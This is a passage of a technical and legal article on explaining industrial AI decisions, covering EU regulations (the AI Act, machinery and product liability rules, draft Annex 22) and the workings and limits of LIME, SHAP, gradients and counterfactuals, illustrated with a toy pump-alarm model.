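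Under Article 13, a system must be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. Its instructions must cover matters such as accuracy, known risks and, "where applicable", its technical ability to provide information that helps explain its output. On a lenient reading, a supplier whose system has no explanation feature has nothing to describe under that last item, but a stricter reading is that a bare score of 0.86 that no operator can interpret already breaches the general duty. Panigutti and colleagues concluded in *The role of explainable AI in the context of the AI Act* (2023) that the drafts of the act neither required explainable AI nor banned black boxes. That conclusion seems to hold for the final wording.

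Article 14 requires that the people who oversee a system be able to understand its limits, resist relying on it too much, interpret its output, override it and stop it. The article mentions available interpretation tools as something to take into account. Such a tool could be SHAP or a plain chart of the last hundred vibration readings next to the alarm.

Authorities have the strongest inspection powers. They can obtain a provider's documentation and training data, and even the source code if documents and tests are not enough to establish whether the system complies. A plant that only uses the system has no such power. The European Union's omnibus strengthens the position of firms that build high-risk systems from other companies' parts. These firms and their suppliers must agree in writing on the information and technical access needed for compliance, and a breach can now lead to a fine.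 This could help the maker of a gas-network controller that contains another company's locked model, but the network's operator would still have to negotiate its own contract.

### The right to an explanation

The AI Act gives some people a right to an explanation. Article 86, in the European Commission's consolidated text, applies when a deployer bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system. If the decision has legal or similarly serious effects on a person, and that person considers it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights, they can obtain "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and of the main elements of the decision. A deployer might satisfy this by describing the procedure, without explaining how the model computed its output.

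The right to an explanation under Article 86 does not cover critical infrastructure. According to the law firm Steptoe, this excludes decisions based on safety components in water, gas, heating or electricity supply, road traffic, or critical digital infrastructure. A household that lost its heating because of such a system could not use Article 86 to demand an explanation. The article also excludes systems that are high-risk only because they belong to a regulated product.

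This leaves factories with little to explain under Article 86 except decisions about their staff. Annex III includes AI that monitors and evaluates workers. If an operator lost a promotion because software rated their responses to alarms as poor, they could ask for an explanation of the rating but not of why the alarms went off.

It is unclear whether that operator could ask for an explanation today. The omnibus postponed the chapter of the act that defines high-risk systems, but not the one that contains Article 86, which has applied since August 2, 2026. An employer could argue that no system is legally high-risk before December 2027, so the right to an explanation cannot apply until then.

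Lawyers long disagreed about whether the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, contains a right to have an individual decision explained. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi (2017), in *Why a Right to Explanation of Automated Decision-Making Does Not Exist in the General Data Protection Regulation*, argued that it doesn't, while Selbst and Powles (2017), in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, argued that it does. In February 2025, the EU's Court of Justice recognized such a right in a case where a mobile phone company had refused an Austrian customer a contract after an automated credit check. The court held that handing over a complex formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling the person how far different data would have changed the result might be enough. A firm can find this out by re-running the decision with altered inputs.

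A legal opinion from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research program, concludes that Article 86 matters only where the GDPR gives no right to an explanation. Neither law gives the manager of the chemical plant that right, because the pump alarm was not a decision about a person.

### What machines must record

The European Union's Machinery Regulation replaces the machinery directive on January 20, 2027, according to the corrected dates listed by IBF Solutions, a machine safety firm. Two of the essential health and safety requirements in the regulation's Annex III concern records.

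One requirement applies to machines with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" that work with some autonomy. If software performs a safety function on such a machine, the control system must be able to record data on its safety-related decisions, and those data must remain available for one year. The other requirement applies to control systems more generally, and says that a log of interventions and of the versions of safety software uploaded after the sale must remain available for five years after each upload.

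Together, these records could help an investigator replicate a decision, but they might not be enough. The annex doesn't specify which data on a decision to record, so a manufacturer might keep the outputs and discard the sensor readings. A list of version numbers doesn't preserve the software itself. The annex also doesn't define "self-evolving", so a supplier could argue that a model frozen before delivery no longer evolves and therefore isn't covered by the one-year duty.

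Both records exist "exclusively" to demonstrate conformity to a national authority that makes a reasoned request. If these rules covered the pump alarm, an authority could demand the data, but the plant manager could not rely on the same clause to find out why production stopped.

The regulation's ergonomics rules require a self-evolving machine, where relevant, to communicate its planned actions to operators in a way they can understand, including "what it is going to do and why". The machine might announce, for example, that its arm is about to swing left to fetch a part. This rule covers only planned actions, so it does not oblige anyone to explain a decision after an accident. If the state of the art makes a requirement in the annex impossible to meet, the manufacturer must come as close to it as possible.

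### When someone is hurt

If the alarm fails to sound and a fragment from the seized bearing injures the mechanic, the mechanic can claim compensation from the alarm's supplier, because the Product Liability Directive treats software as a product. EU countries have until December 9, 2026 to write the directive into national law. It covers products that reach the market after that date, while the 1985 rules still apply to older ones.

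Under Article 9, the mechanic must first present enough facts and evidence to make the claim plausible. The court can then order the supplier to disclose relevant evidence it holds, while protecting trade secrets. It can also require the supplier to present that evidence in an understandable form if the cost is proportionate. If the supplier fails to disclose the evidence, the court must presume that the product was defective.

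Disclosure may not help much if the evidence is a file of the network's weights, so Article 10 adds a presumption for complex cases. The court must presume a defect, a causal link to the injury, or both, if these are excessively difficult for the mechanic to prove, particularly because of technical or scientific complexity, and the mechanic shows that they are likely. According to the directive's preamble, a claimant need not explain an AI system's specific characteristics to establish that difficulty.

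The supplier can rebut either presumption, and good records would help. If it still has the night's readings, it might show that a loose sensor gave the model false data and that the model works correctly on accurate data. The directive doesn't require explainable models, but a supplier who can't explain a decision is more likely to lose in court.

The mechanic generally has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable, but the Machinery Regulation requires decision data to remain available for only one year. A supplier who deletes the data on schedule may have nothing to disclose two years after the accident and nothing with which to rebut a presumption, so it would be prudent to keep the data longer.

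The company running the plant cannot recover losses from the six idle hours under the directive, because only natural persons can claim and the directive excludes damage to property used solely for work. The supply contract governs any claim for lost production.

### Draft rules for drug factories

The draft *Annex 22* comes closest to requiring post-hoc explanation. It is from the European Commission and the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), a group of national inspection authorities. It covers machine-learning models in critical uses, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity. One example is a camera that rejects cracked vials.

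While a firm tests such a model, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to a decision, such as a rejection. "Where applicable", the firm should use methods such as SHAP or LIME, or visual tools such as heat maps, to highlight the main factors. Before anyone approves the test results, someone has to review the features to ensure that the model relies on appropriate ones. This assumes that the methods identify the features the model used.

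The draft requires feature attribution only during testing. If the camera passes a cracked vial a year later, this section does not require an explanation of that decision.

Annex 22 is stricter about replication than the other texts. Models in critical uses should be static, meaning they stop learning before they go into service, and deterministic, meaning identical inputs give identical outputs. The draft excludes large language models from such uses. It also calls for controls that detect unauthorized changes to a model, and for factories to keep the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects. Even when a model is deterministic, LIME's explanations of it may vary from run to run unless the firm fixes the random seed, because LIME draws random samples.

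A factory can also review each decision carefully and still miss a fault common to all of them. In Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*, the consultant Sachin Bhandari describes a client's AI tool for rating incidents in drug production. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the client also used it at a packaging site. It looked for words such as "sterile", did not find them, and rated every incident at the packaging site as medium or low risk. Each rating looked plausible to the quality staff who approved it. The error became apparent only when a review compared several months of ratings by site. Draft Annex 22 does provide for regular checks on a model's performance and on whether its inputs still match its intended use.

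Annex 22 was still a draft in early November 2026, when Bhandari's column appeared. A 2025 consultation drew about 1,300 comments. *New EMA GMP Guidelines in the next three Years* summarizes a work plan under which the European Medicines Agency (EMA) would send the Commission a final text by the end of 2026. EMA's *Final Minutes* (2026), from a June meeting, put publication in early 2027. The rules may still change considerably. EMA held an expert workshop in summer 2026 and is reconsidering the exclusion of generative and continuously learning models.

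### Aviation and critical services in South Korea

The EU's aviation safety agency, EASA, distinguishes between audiences for explanations, which most of these laws do not. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, which is guidance and not law, separates operational explainability from development and post-operational explainability. Operational explainability is for the people who use a system, such as pilots, who need relevant information at the right moment and in suitable detail. Development and post-operational explainability is for developers, certifying authorities and accident investigators, who have more time and need more depth. For investigators, the paper also calls for a way to record the operational data needed to explain the system's behavior afterwards.

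In November 2025, EASA proposed more formal guidance on trustworthy AI. Under the European Union's omnibus, future aviation rules on AI safety components must take into account the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including those on logs and interpretable output.

South Korea comes closer than the EU to a general duty to explain industrial decisions. Its AI Basic Act, which took effect in January 2026, covers "high-impact" AI in fields including energy supply, drinking water and nuclear facilities. Operators must have a plan for explaining the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and, in outline, the training data. EU law, by contrast, excludes much of this infrastructure from its individual right to an explanation. The Korean duty applies only as far as is technically feasible, however, and the act doesn't specify a method, so how much an operator must explain about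 a neural network depends on what the authorities consider feasible.

### Voluntary standards

Technical standards could settle what "sufficiently transparent" means in practice, but the standards for the AI Act are late. Two existing documents address explanation and transparency directly, and both are voluntary unless a law or contract refers to them.

ISO/IEC TS 6254, published in 2025, describes ways to make AI systems explainable and relates them to the aims of groups such as users, industry and policymakers over a system's life. It is a technical specification, which is less settled than a full international standard. It can help a plant choose a method, but it does not set a test that an explanation must pass.

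IEEE 7001, from 2021, defines transparency levels from 0 to 5 for five groups: users, the public, safety certifiers, accident investigators, and lawyers or expert witnesses. For users, the lower levels cover documents and training. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something, and at level 4, what it would do in a given situation. The levels for investigators cover what the system records.

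A buyer can use the standard to specify a system before it is built. For a pump alarm, the plant could request level 3 for its operators and a separate level for investigators, rather than just asking for a "transparent" system. It would then know what kind of explanation to expect at the next alarm, though someone would still have to check that the explanation matched what the network had computed.

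## How post-hoc explanation methods work

The four families of post-hoc explanation method that matter most in industry are local surrogates, Shapley values, gradient heatmaps and counterfactuals. The draft Annex 22 names two methods: LIME, which is a local surrogate, and SHAP, which calculates Shapley values. They are also the most widely used methods in fault diagnosis, according to *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring with multi-evidence reasoning in CNC machining* (2026).

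The pump network has 200 inputs, too many to follow by hand, so a toy model will stand in for it. Let t be 1 if the temperature is high and 0 if it is normal, and let v be the same for vibration. The toy model's score is

f = 4t + 2v + 6tv

and the alarm sounds above 5. The last term is an interaction, which adds 6 points only when both readings are high. On the night of the false alarm both were, so the score was 12. High temperature alone would have given 4 and high vibration alone 2, and the alarm would have stayed silent.

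| Method | What an engineer can find out | Result for the pump alarm | Industrial task it suits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local surrogate (LIME) | Which simple formula imitates the model around this input | −1.5 + 7t + 5v | Fault diagnosis from sensor data |
| Shapley values (SHAP) | How many points each input added, compared with a baseline | Temperature 7, vibration 5 | Failure prediction, anomaly detection |
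| Gradient | How fast the score changes if one input changes slightly | Temperature 10, vibration 8 | Locating defects in images or events in signals |
| Counterfactual | Which small change would have altered the decision | Normal temperature, or normal vibration | Finding a process setting to change |

All of these results are arithmetically correct. They differ because of the interaction, which adds 6 points that neither sensor produces alone. If the model had been f = 4t + 2v, the surrogate, the Shapley values and the gradient would all have assigned 4 to temperature and 2 to vibration.

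### Local surrogates

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It works in five steps:

1. Divide the input into parts that a person can recognize, such as sensors or patches of an image.
2. Create variants of the input, often thousands, by switching off random parts. In an image, a switched-off patch turns gray.
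3. Run the model on every variant.
4. Give each variant a weight that shrinks with its distance from the original.
5. Fit a simple formula to the model's outputs, usually a weighted sum of a few parts.

The fit minimizes Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))² + Ω(g), where f is the model, g is the simple formula, z is a variant, π(z) is its weight, and Ω(g) is a penalty for the complexity of g. The weight is exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the distance between z and the original input and σ is a width that the analyst chooses.

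The toy pump model has only four possible inputs, so no sampling is necessary. If all four get equal weight, the best fit is g = −1.5 + 7t + 5v.

| Temperature | Vibration | Model's score | Model's decision | Surrogate's score | Surrogate's decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | Normal | 0 | Silent | −1.5 | Silent |
| High | Normal | 4 | Silent | 5.5 | Alarm |
| Normal | High | 2 | Silent | 3.5 | Silent |
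| High | High | 12 | Alarm | 10.5 | Alarm |

The surrogate accounts for 89% of the variation in the model's scores, which makes it a good summary. But it predicts an alarm for high temperature alone, where the model raises none, so it does not replicate one of the four decisions. A plant manager who relied on it would wrongly conclude that a hot day could stop the production line.

A narrower width fixes this error. If the weight falls to a tenth with each input that changes, the best fit becomes roughly −5 + 9.5t + 7.5v, and the surrogate matches the model on all four decisions. But it now gives a cool, quiet pump a score of −5, where the model gives 0. Temperature's coefficient has also risen from 7 to 9.5, although neither the model nor the alarm has changed.

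Ribeiro and colleagues suggest estimating how well the surrogate fits the sampled variants and showing the user that estimate. They also point out that the choice of parts limits what LIME can explain. For example, if a model labels photographs "retro" because of their sepia tint, no list of present and absent patches can express that. An inspection camera that reacts to the overall brightness of the factory lighting would have the same problem.

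### Shapley values

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing the winnings of a joint game among its players. Explanation methods treat the inputs as the players and the model's score as the winnings.

For the pump, the calculation starts from a baseline in which both readings are normal and raises them to their actual values one at a time. If temperature is raised first, the score goes from 0 to 4, and raising vibration then takes it to 12, so temperature gets 4 points and vibration gets 8. If vibration is raised first, it gets 2 points and temperature gets 10. The average over both orders is 7 points for temperature and 5 for vibration, which add up to the full 12.

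With n inputs, the Shapley value of input i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × [f(S ∪ {i}) − f(S)]

The sum runs over every set S of other inputs. f(S) is the score when the inputs in S have their actual values and the rest are at the baseline. The fraction is the share of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before input i.

Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, based SHAP on Shapley values. They showed that LIME and five other methods all produce the same kind of explanation, a constant plus one number per input, and proved that only Shapley values give such an explanation three properties they considered desirable. They described LIME's weights as heuristic and derived new ones that make LIME's regression return Shapley values. The new weights force the explanation to match the model exactly at the baseline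 and at the input being explained.

For the pump, this formula is 7t + 5v. It correctly gives 0 for the cool, quiet pump and 12 for the night of the alarm, but it gives 7 for high temperature alone, while the model gives 4. An engineer who sees "temperature: 7" next to an alarm threshold of 5 could easily conclude, wrongly, that heat alone would have set off the alarm.

An exact calculation needs the score for every combination of inputs, and the real pump network has about 10^60 combinations. Kernel SHAP, the general-purpose version, therefore runs the regression on a sample of them. Tree SHAP, a faster version for sets of decision trees, calculates exact values. Its number of steps grows with T × L × D², where T is the number of trees, L is the number of leaves (end points) per tree and D is the depth. For 500 trees, each six questions deep with 64 leaves, that product is about 1.2 million.

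Engineers can also group the inputs. *Explainable AI to Improve Machine Learning Reliability for Industrial Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026) describes TimeSHAP and WindowSHAP, which speed up the calculation for machine data recorded over time and account for the order of the readings. If an engineer groups the pump's 200 readings into two blocks, one per sensor, the calculation needs only four scores, but the result can't show which minute of vibration mattered.

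Explaining failure predictions is a typical use of SHAP. *An Empirical Study on Predictive Maintenance for Component X* (Dimidov et al., 2026) used it to explain individual predictions about a component in Scania trucks. In the test, the study's model put 2,928 of the 4,903 trucks that were not close to a failure into the most urgent of five classes. That may be sensible if a breakdown costs far more than a workshop visit, but it gives a fleet manager many alarms to ask about. Another method, *ShaTS* (2025), applies Shapley values to anomaly detection in networked industrial equipment.

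### Gradients and heatmaps

A gradient measures how fast the score changes when one input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. Calculating it for the pump requires letting t and v take values between 0 and 1. The gradients are then 4 + 6v for temperature and 2 + 6t for vibration, or 10 and 8 on the night of the alarm. They add up to 18 rather than 12 because each includes all 6 points of the interaction.

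*Robustness of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Industrial Process Modelling* (Kantz, Staudinger et al., 2024) distinguishes an input's effect, meaning how the output would change if the input changed, from its contribution to the output. Gradients estimate the effect, while LIME and SHAP estimate the contribution. The paper's example is a model that predicts the carbon content of steel in a simulated electric arc furnace. An operator about to inject more carbon needs to know the effect, while an investigator asking why last night's steel contained too much carbon is more interested in the contribution.

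A gradient can also be zero for an input that mattered. In *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017), Sundararajan, Taly and Yan give the example of a score that rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, although this input produced the whole score. The same could happen when a pump vibrates so strongly that the alarm score has reached its maximum.

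Their solution, integrated gradients, averages the gradient along a straight line from a baseline x′ to the actual input x, and multiplies the average by the input's total change:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both pump inputs equal α. The average of 4 + 6α is 7 and the average of 2 + 6α is 5, the same as the Shapley values. Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 points. With 20 points, the pump's values are 7.15 and 5.15, a total of 12.3. With a single point, they are 10 and 8 again. Sundararajan and colleagues advise developers to compare the total with the actual change in the score, here 12, and to use more points if the gap is too large.

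Integrated gradients and Shapley values don't always agree. Suppose a score equals the smaller of two readings, and the readings rise from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the first reading because it is the smaller one throughout the rise, whereas Shapley values split the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues prefer integrated gradients for other reasons, but concede that choosing between these two answers is "somewhat subjective".

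Inspection cameras often use convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image and record in a feature map where each filter responded. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, turn the maps from the last such layer into a heatmap:

αₖ = average over all positions of ∂y/∂Aₖ

heatmap = max(0, Σ αₖAₖ)

Here y is the score for one class, such as "cracked", and Aₖ is the k-th feature map. The weight αₖ estimates how much the score rises when filter k responds more strongly.

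The same calculation works on a signal. A convolutional version of the pump alarm might divide the vibration record into four windows. One filter detects bursts and responds with (0, 0, 2, 1), and another detects smooth running and responds with (1, 1, 0, 0). If their weights are 3 and −1, the weighted sum is (−1, −1, 6, 3). Grad-CAM highlights the third window most strongly. It replaces the negative numbers with zero, so the heatmap doesn't show the evidence against an alarm in the first two windows. *Multi-Agent System-driven Digital Twins for predictive maintenance* (2026) recommends one-dimensional Grad-CAM for finding the relevant moment in a signal, alongside SHAP for finding each input's contribution.

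Grad-CAM heatmaps are coarse. The maps that Selvaraju and colleagues describe have 14 × 14 cells, so each cell covers 16 × 16 pixels of a 224 × 224 image. If a hairline crack and a speck of dust beside it fall in the same cell, the heatmap cannot show which of them affected the network's output.

### Counterfactuals

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the input that would have changed the output. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2017) proposes finding one by searching for an altered input x′ that minimizes

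λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part measures how far the altered input's score is from the desired score y′, and the second measures how far the altered input is from the original. The search raises λ step by step until the altered input's score is close enough to y′.

The pump alarm has two counterfactuals. The score would have been 2 with normal temperature and 4 with normal vibration, so either change would have silenced the alarm. A mechanic who sees only the temperature counterfactual might replace the temperature sensor and never check the vibration. The 2017 paper warns that when a counterfactual leaves a variable unchanged, this is no evidence that the variable was irrelevant, and it suggests giving people several counterfactuals.

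An engineer can check a counterfactual by replaying the decision with the altered readings, which is a clear advantage over LIME and SHAP.

Which counterfactual is closest depends on how the analyst measures distance. Suppose the pump's readings were 91 °C and 8 millimeters per second, and the normal range ends at 85 °C and 7 millimeters per second. In raw numbers, vibration has to fall by 1 or temperature by 6, so the search picks vibration. The paper recommends dividing each change by the variable's typical deviation in the data. If that is 6 °C for temperature and 0.5 millimeters per second for vibration, the distances become 1 for temperature and 2 for vibration, and the search picks temperature.

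The paper gives a more extreme example from a network that predicts law students' grades. For a student with an earlier grade average of 3.7 and an entrance test score of 48, a search using unscaled squared distances returned an impossible grade average of −1.6. With the recommended distance measure, the search kept the grade average at 3.7 and lowered the test score to 32.4.

Useful counterfactuals are harder to find for images. A search for the smallest change that makes an inspection camera accept a cracked vial may return the same picture with a faint pattern of altered pixels and the crack still in place. The paper acknowledges this problem and calls for more research before anyone relies on counterfactuals for images.

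The search also uses no knowledge of physical cause and effect. A lower temperature reading would have prevented the pump alarm, but pointing a fan at the sensor would lower the reading without repairing a worn bearing.

### Choices that change the explanation

Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, conclude that every feature attribution method relies on assumptions. One example is the kernel width in LIME, which the analyst chooses. A plant manager may receive a report that contains only a bar chart and does not mention the analyst's choices.

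The choice of baseline may matter most. Compared with a cool, quiet pump, temperature contributed 7 points and vibration 5. On a summer afternoon the temperature might be high anyway, and an analyst could reasonably use (1, 0) as the baseline. Temperature then contributes nothing because it matches the baseline, and vibration contributes the full 8-point rise from 4 to 12. Integrated gradients change in the same way. Sarpong and Commey present a similar example and consider both answers valid because they make different comparisons.

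In a dispute over the false alarm, the choice of baseline could shift the blame. Vibration accounts for 5 points out of 12 under the cool baseline and for everything under the hot one. The contractor who fitted a loose vibration sensor would therefore prefer the cool baseline, while the firm responsible for cooling the pump would prefer the hot one.

The baseline can hide a defect. Sundararajan and colleagues used a black image as the baseline for object recognition. Integrated gradients multiply by the difference between each pixel and the baseline, so a completely black pixel always gets zero attribution with this baseline. If a camera rejects a white panel because of a black scratch, the scratch's pixels would get no attribution. Sarpong and Commey advise against black baselines for images and suggest a blurred or average image instead.

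When sensors are correlated, users must also choose how SHAP treats an input as absent. One option is to replace its reading with values from the records, regardless of what the other sensors show. This can produce the same unrealistic inputs as a replay, such as a bearing that runs hot without vibrating. The model gives that bearing a score of 4, which may be more or less arbitrary. If training had led to a score of 8 instead, the Shapley values would be 9 and 3 rather than 7 and 5, even though the model's scores for real bearings would be the same.

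The other option is to fill in values that normally accompany the remaining readings. This avoids unrealistic combinations but can credit a sensor that the model does not use. Suppose the model were f = 12t, and temperature and vibration were both high in 10% of the records and never high separately. A record with both high would score 12 against an average of 1.2, leaving 10.8 points to divide. Since either reading reveals the other, each sensor would get 5.4 points, although the model never uses vibration. With independent replacement, temperature would correctly get all 10.8.

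Lundberg and Lee define SHAP in the second way but offer independent replacement as a shortcut. Sarpong and Commey describe this shortcut as Kernel SHAP's default and report that researchers disagree about which approach is right. Independent replacement seems better for finding out what a model computed, provided someone checks how much the result depends on unrealistic inputs.

The number of samples also affects how accurate the estimate is. In the pump example, temperature adds 4 points in one order and 10 in the other, so the true average is 7. An estimate from nine random draws of the order would typically miss that by about 1 point, and an estimate from 900 by about 0.1. *LLM-coupled interpretable tool wear monitoring* notes that such variation between runs may be a concern in safety-critical work. Fixing the random seed makes the estimate repeatable but no more accurate.

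Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting these choices, including the baseline, the treatment of absent inputs, the number of samples and the seeds. A plant could ask for the same items in its supply contract, then recalculate the supplier's explanation or try a different baseline.

### Why engineers use these methods

LIME, Kernel SHAP and some counterfactual searches work on any kind of model and need only the ability to run it. The plant with the locked controller could therefore use them without the supplier's help, as long as the controller accepts altered readings. Gradient methods need access to the network's internals.

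Post-hoc explanations usually take little computing time. In 2016, Ribeiro and colleagues explained a prediction from a set of 1,000 decision trees in under three seconds on a laptop, using 5,000 variants of the input. Explaining a prediction from an image network took about ten minutes. Grad-CAM needs only one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it is easily fast enough to use while an engineer reviews rejected parts.

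These methods have also exposed faults that were not apparent from accuracy figures. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a program that classified online messages as being about Christianity or atheism, with 94% accuracy on messages not used in training. LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were about atheism. A factory model that recognizes defects by a batch label in the corner of the picture would have the same kind of fault.

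Sundararajan and colleagues used integrated gradients to find a design error in a network that predicts the activity of molecules. The method gave several atoms in a molecule identical values, although the atoms had different neighbors. The researchers then examined the network's structure and found that it did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms.

In both cases, the explanation was a lead that the researchers could check. Ribeiro and colleagues could count the word in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues could examine the network's design. A wrong lead would have wasted some of their time. *Neuro-symbolic AI for Predictive Maintenance (PdM)* (2026) lists similar uses in maintenance, including debugging models, tracing root causes and noticing when the data have changed. In all of these, an engineer can usually check the lead against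 the machine or its records. A customer or a court that receives only a bar chart usually has no way to check it.

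## What can be proved about post-hoc explanations

A customer or court that cannot check an explanation might still accept it if the method came with a mathematical guarantee. SHAP is based on Shapley values, which Lundberg and Lee proved are the only values that meet their three conditions for dividing a model's score among its inputs. Meeting those conditions doesn't ensure that a person can draw correct conclusions from the numbers, and researchers have since proved that several common conclusions do not follow.

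### Predicting the effect of a changed reading

If SHAP attributes a large share of a pump's alarm score to vibration, an engineer will probably infer that slightly less vibration would have lowered the score. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022, published in PNAS in 2024), Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues proved that this inference may be no better than a guess.

Their theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. A *complete* method gives attributions that add up to the difference between the model's score for the actual input and its average score over the baseline:

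Σ φⱼ = f(x) − E[f(X)]

Here φⱼ is the attribution of input j, x is the actual input, and X is drawn from the baseline. If the baseline is a single input x′, the right-hand side is f(x) − f(x′). A method is *linear* if it treats inputs separately whenever the model does. For example, if the score is the sum of a function of temperature and a function of vibration, the attribution of vibration must depend only on the vibration function. SHAP and integrated gradients meet both conditions.

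The theorem also assumes that the reading can vary continuously around its actual value and that the baseline extends beyond the range of changes the engineer is asking about. The family of possible models must include some that behave one way near the actual reading and another way farther off. Neural networks of ordinary size easily meet this last condition.

Suppose the engineer has only the attributions and must decide whether the score rises or falls with vibration. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the engineer can do no better than a coin toss. The chance of being right about the hardest rising model and the chance of being right about the hardest falling model add up to at most 1, which is the total for a coin toss.

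Three models that use only vibration illustrate the reason. The actual reading is 8 millimeters per second and the baseline is 4.

| Vibration | Score of model A | Score of model B | Score of model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 (baseline) | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.86 |
| 7.5 | 0.76 | 0.96 | 0.76 |
| 8 (actual) | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 |
| 8.5 | 0.96 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| Attribution of vibration | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |

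When a model has a single input, completeness requires the attribution to equal the score for 8 minus the score for 4. Models A and B therefore get the same attribution, although a small drop in vibration lowers A's score and raises B's. Models A and C respond identically to small changes, but their attributions differ because their scores differ at the distant baseline. The argument extends to models with more inputs because, by linearity, adding a separate term for temperature does not change the attribution of vibration.

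A positive attribution therefore doesn't prove that raising the input raises the score, nor does a zero prove that the model ignores the input. Bilodeau and colleagues quote an example of the second mistake, a study of clinical trials that took Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results.

A worst case might be rare in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also examined a simple family of models, f(x) = axⁿ − x, where the coefficient a is drawn from a normal distribution. For the input and baselines they chose, the attribution had the opposite sign to the slope in at least a quarter of the models. They also trained ordinary networks on standard datasets and found that SHAP and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost all cases.

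The attributions are still correct. Vibration's contribution of 0.50 is the amount by which model A's score at 8 exceeds its score at 4. The engineer's mistake is to treat that contribution as vibration's effect. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a plain gradient always detects whether a model responds to a small enough change, but for larger changes the gradient can fail too.

They also offer a constructive reply, which is to state the question exactly and then put it to the model. Suppose the plant wants to know whether raising one reading by up to 5% of its range can change the score by at least 0.01. Staff can run the model on randomly chosen readings within that 5% and see whether the score moves. If the score never changes faster than a known rate L, then n runs detect a real response with probability

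1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ

where δ is the size of the range and ε is the smallest change that matters. The test never reports a response that isn't there. With δ = 0.05, ε = 0.01 and L = 1, five runs are enough for a 92% chance of detection.

The number of runs grows exponentially with the number of inputs that may change together. For ten inputs, Bilodeau and colleagues estimate that roughly 20,000 runs are needed for a chance of success above 90%. A computer could run the small pump network that many times in seconds, but nobody could test all 200 of its readings together this way. The plant must also know a limit on L, which a supplier may not provide. Still, most disputes over an alarm involve one or a few sensors, and for those a direct test gives an answer that SHAP cannot guarantee.

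### Credit for background vibration

An engineer who looks only at contributions can still be misled about the machine. Suppose a sensor on the bearing reads 8, of which wear causes 3 and the machines next door cause 5. A second sensor, on the floor, picks up only the machines next door and reads 5. The model subtracts the floor reading from the bearing reading and gets 3, the correct value for wear.

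With zero readings as the baseline, SHAP and integrated gradients assign 8 to the bearing sensor and −5 to the floor sensor. Yet the floor reading carries no information about wear, because it would be 5 whether the bearing was new or ruined.

Statisticians call such an input a suppressor variable. *Theoretical Behavior of XAI Methods in the Presence of Suppressor Variables* (Wilming, Kieslich and colleagues, 2023) analyzes the best possible linear classifier for two inputs whose noise is correlated and normally distributed. Only one of the inputs is related to the correct answer. The paper counts an input as important only if it is statistically associated with the correct answer, and then works out how much importance each explanation method assigns to the suppressor.

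A suppressor is an input that is statistically unrelated to the target but helps a model remove noise from an informative input. Gradients, LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and counterfactuals all attributed part of the decision to the suppressor when the noise in the two inputs was correlated. So did pixel flipping, a common test of faithfulness that removes inputs and measures how much the predictions get worse. Keeping only the inputs with the largest attributions doesn't solve the problem, because a suppressor's weight can be more than twice that of the informative input.

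This happens because the model is accurate. The best classifier has to use the background reading to cancel the background, so any method that measures what the model uses will detect that reading.

Other methods gave the suppressor exactly zero, and they did so by using the statistics of the training data as well as the model. One of them, which Haufe and colleagues proposed in 2014, measures how each reading varies together with the model's output. Call the wear z and the background b, and assume they are independent. The bearing sensor then reads z + b, the floor sensor reads b, and the output is z:

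Cov(z + b, z) = Var(z)

Cov(b, z) = 0

Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025) extended this idea to non-linear models in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*. Their method starts from a local explanation such as LIME's and corrects it for suppressors. It reduced false credit on a benchmark built for the purpose but did not eliminate it.

The score of zero is open to dispute. Wilming and colleagues call their definition of importance tentative and note that real suppressors are rarely completely unrelated to the target. A more serious objection is that the model does use the floor sensor. If that sensor's cable breaks and its reading drops from 5 to 0, the model outputs 8 and raises a false alarm. With a baseline of normal readings, 5 for each sensor, SHAP assigns 3 to the bearing sensor and 5 to the floor sensor, which points the investigator to the broken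 cable. Haufe's method would still give the floor sensor zero.

Crediting the suppressor is useful for tracing a fault in the model's inputs, but it is misleading for a mechanic deciding whether to open the housing, because −5 looks like evidence of a healthy bearing.

Counterfactuals can be even more confusing. The smallest change that lowers the output from 3 to 2 is to reduce the bearing reading by 0.5 and raise the floor reading by 0.5. *Explainable AI needs formalization* (2024) warns that acting on such advice may not affect the real target. Shaking the floor harder would raise both readings and leave the bearing just as worn.

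### Shapley values for inputs that could not matter

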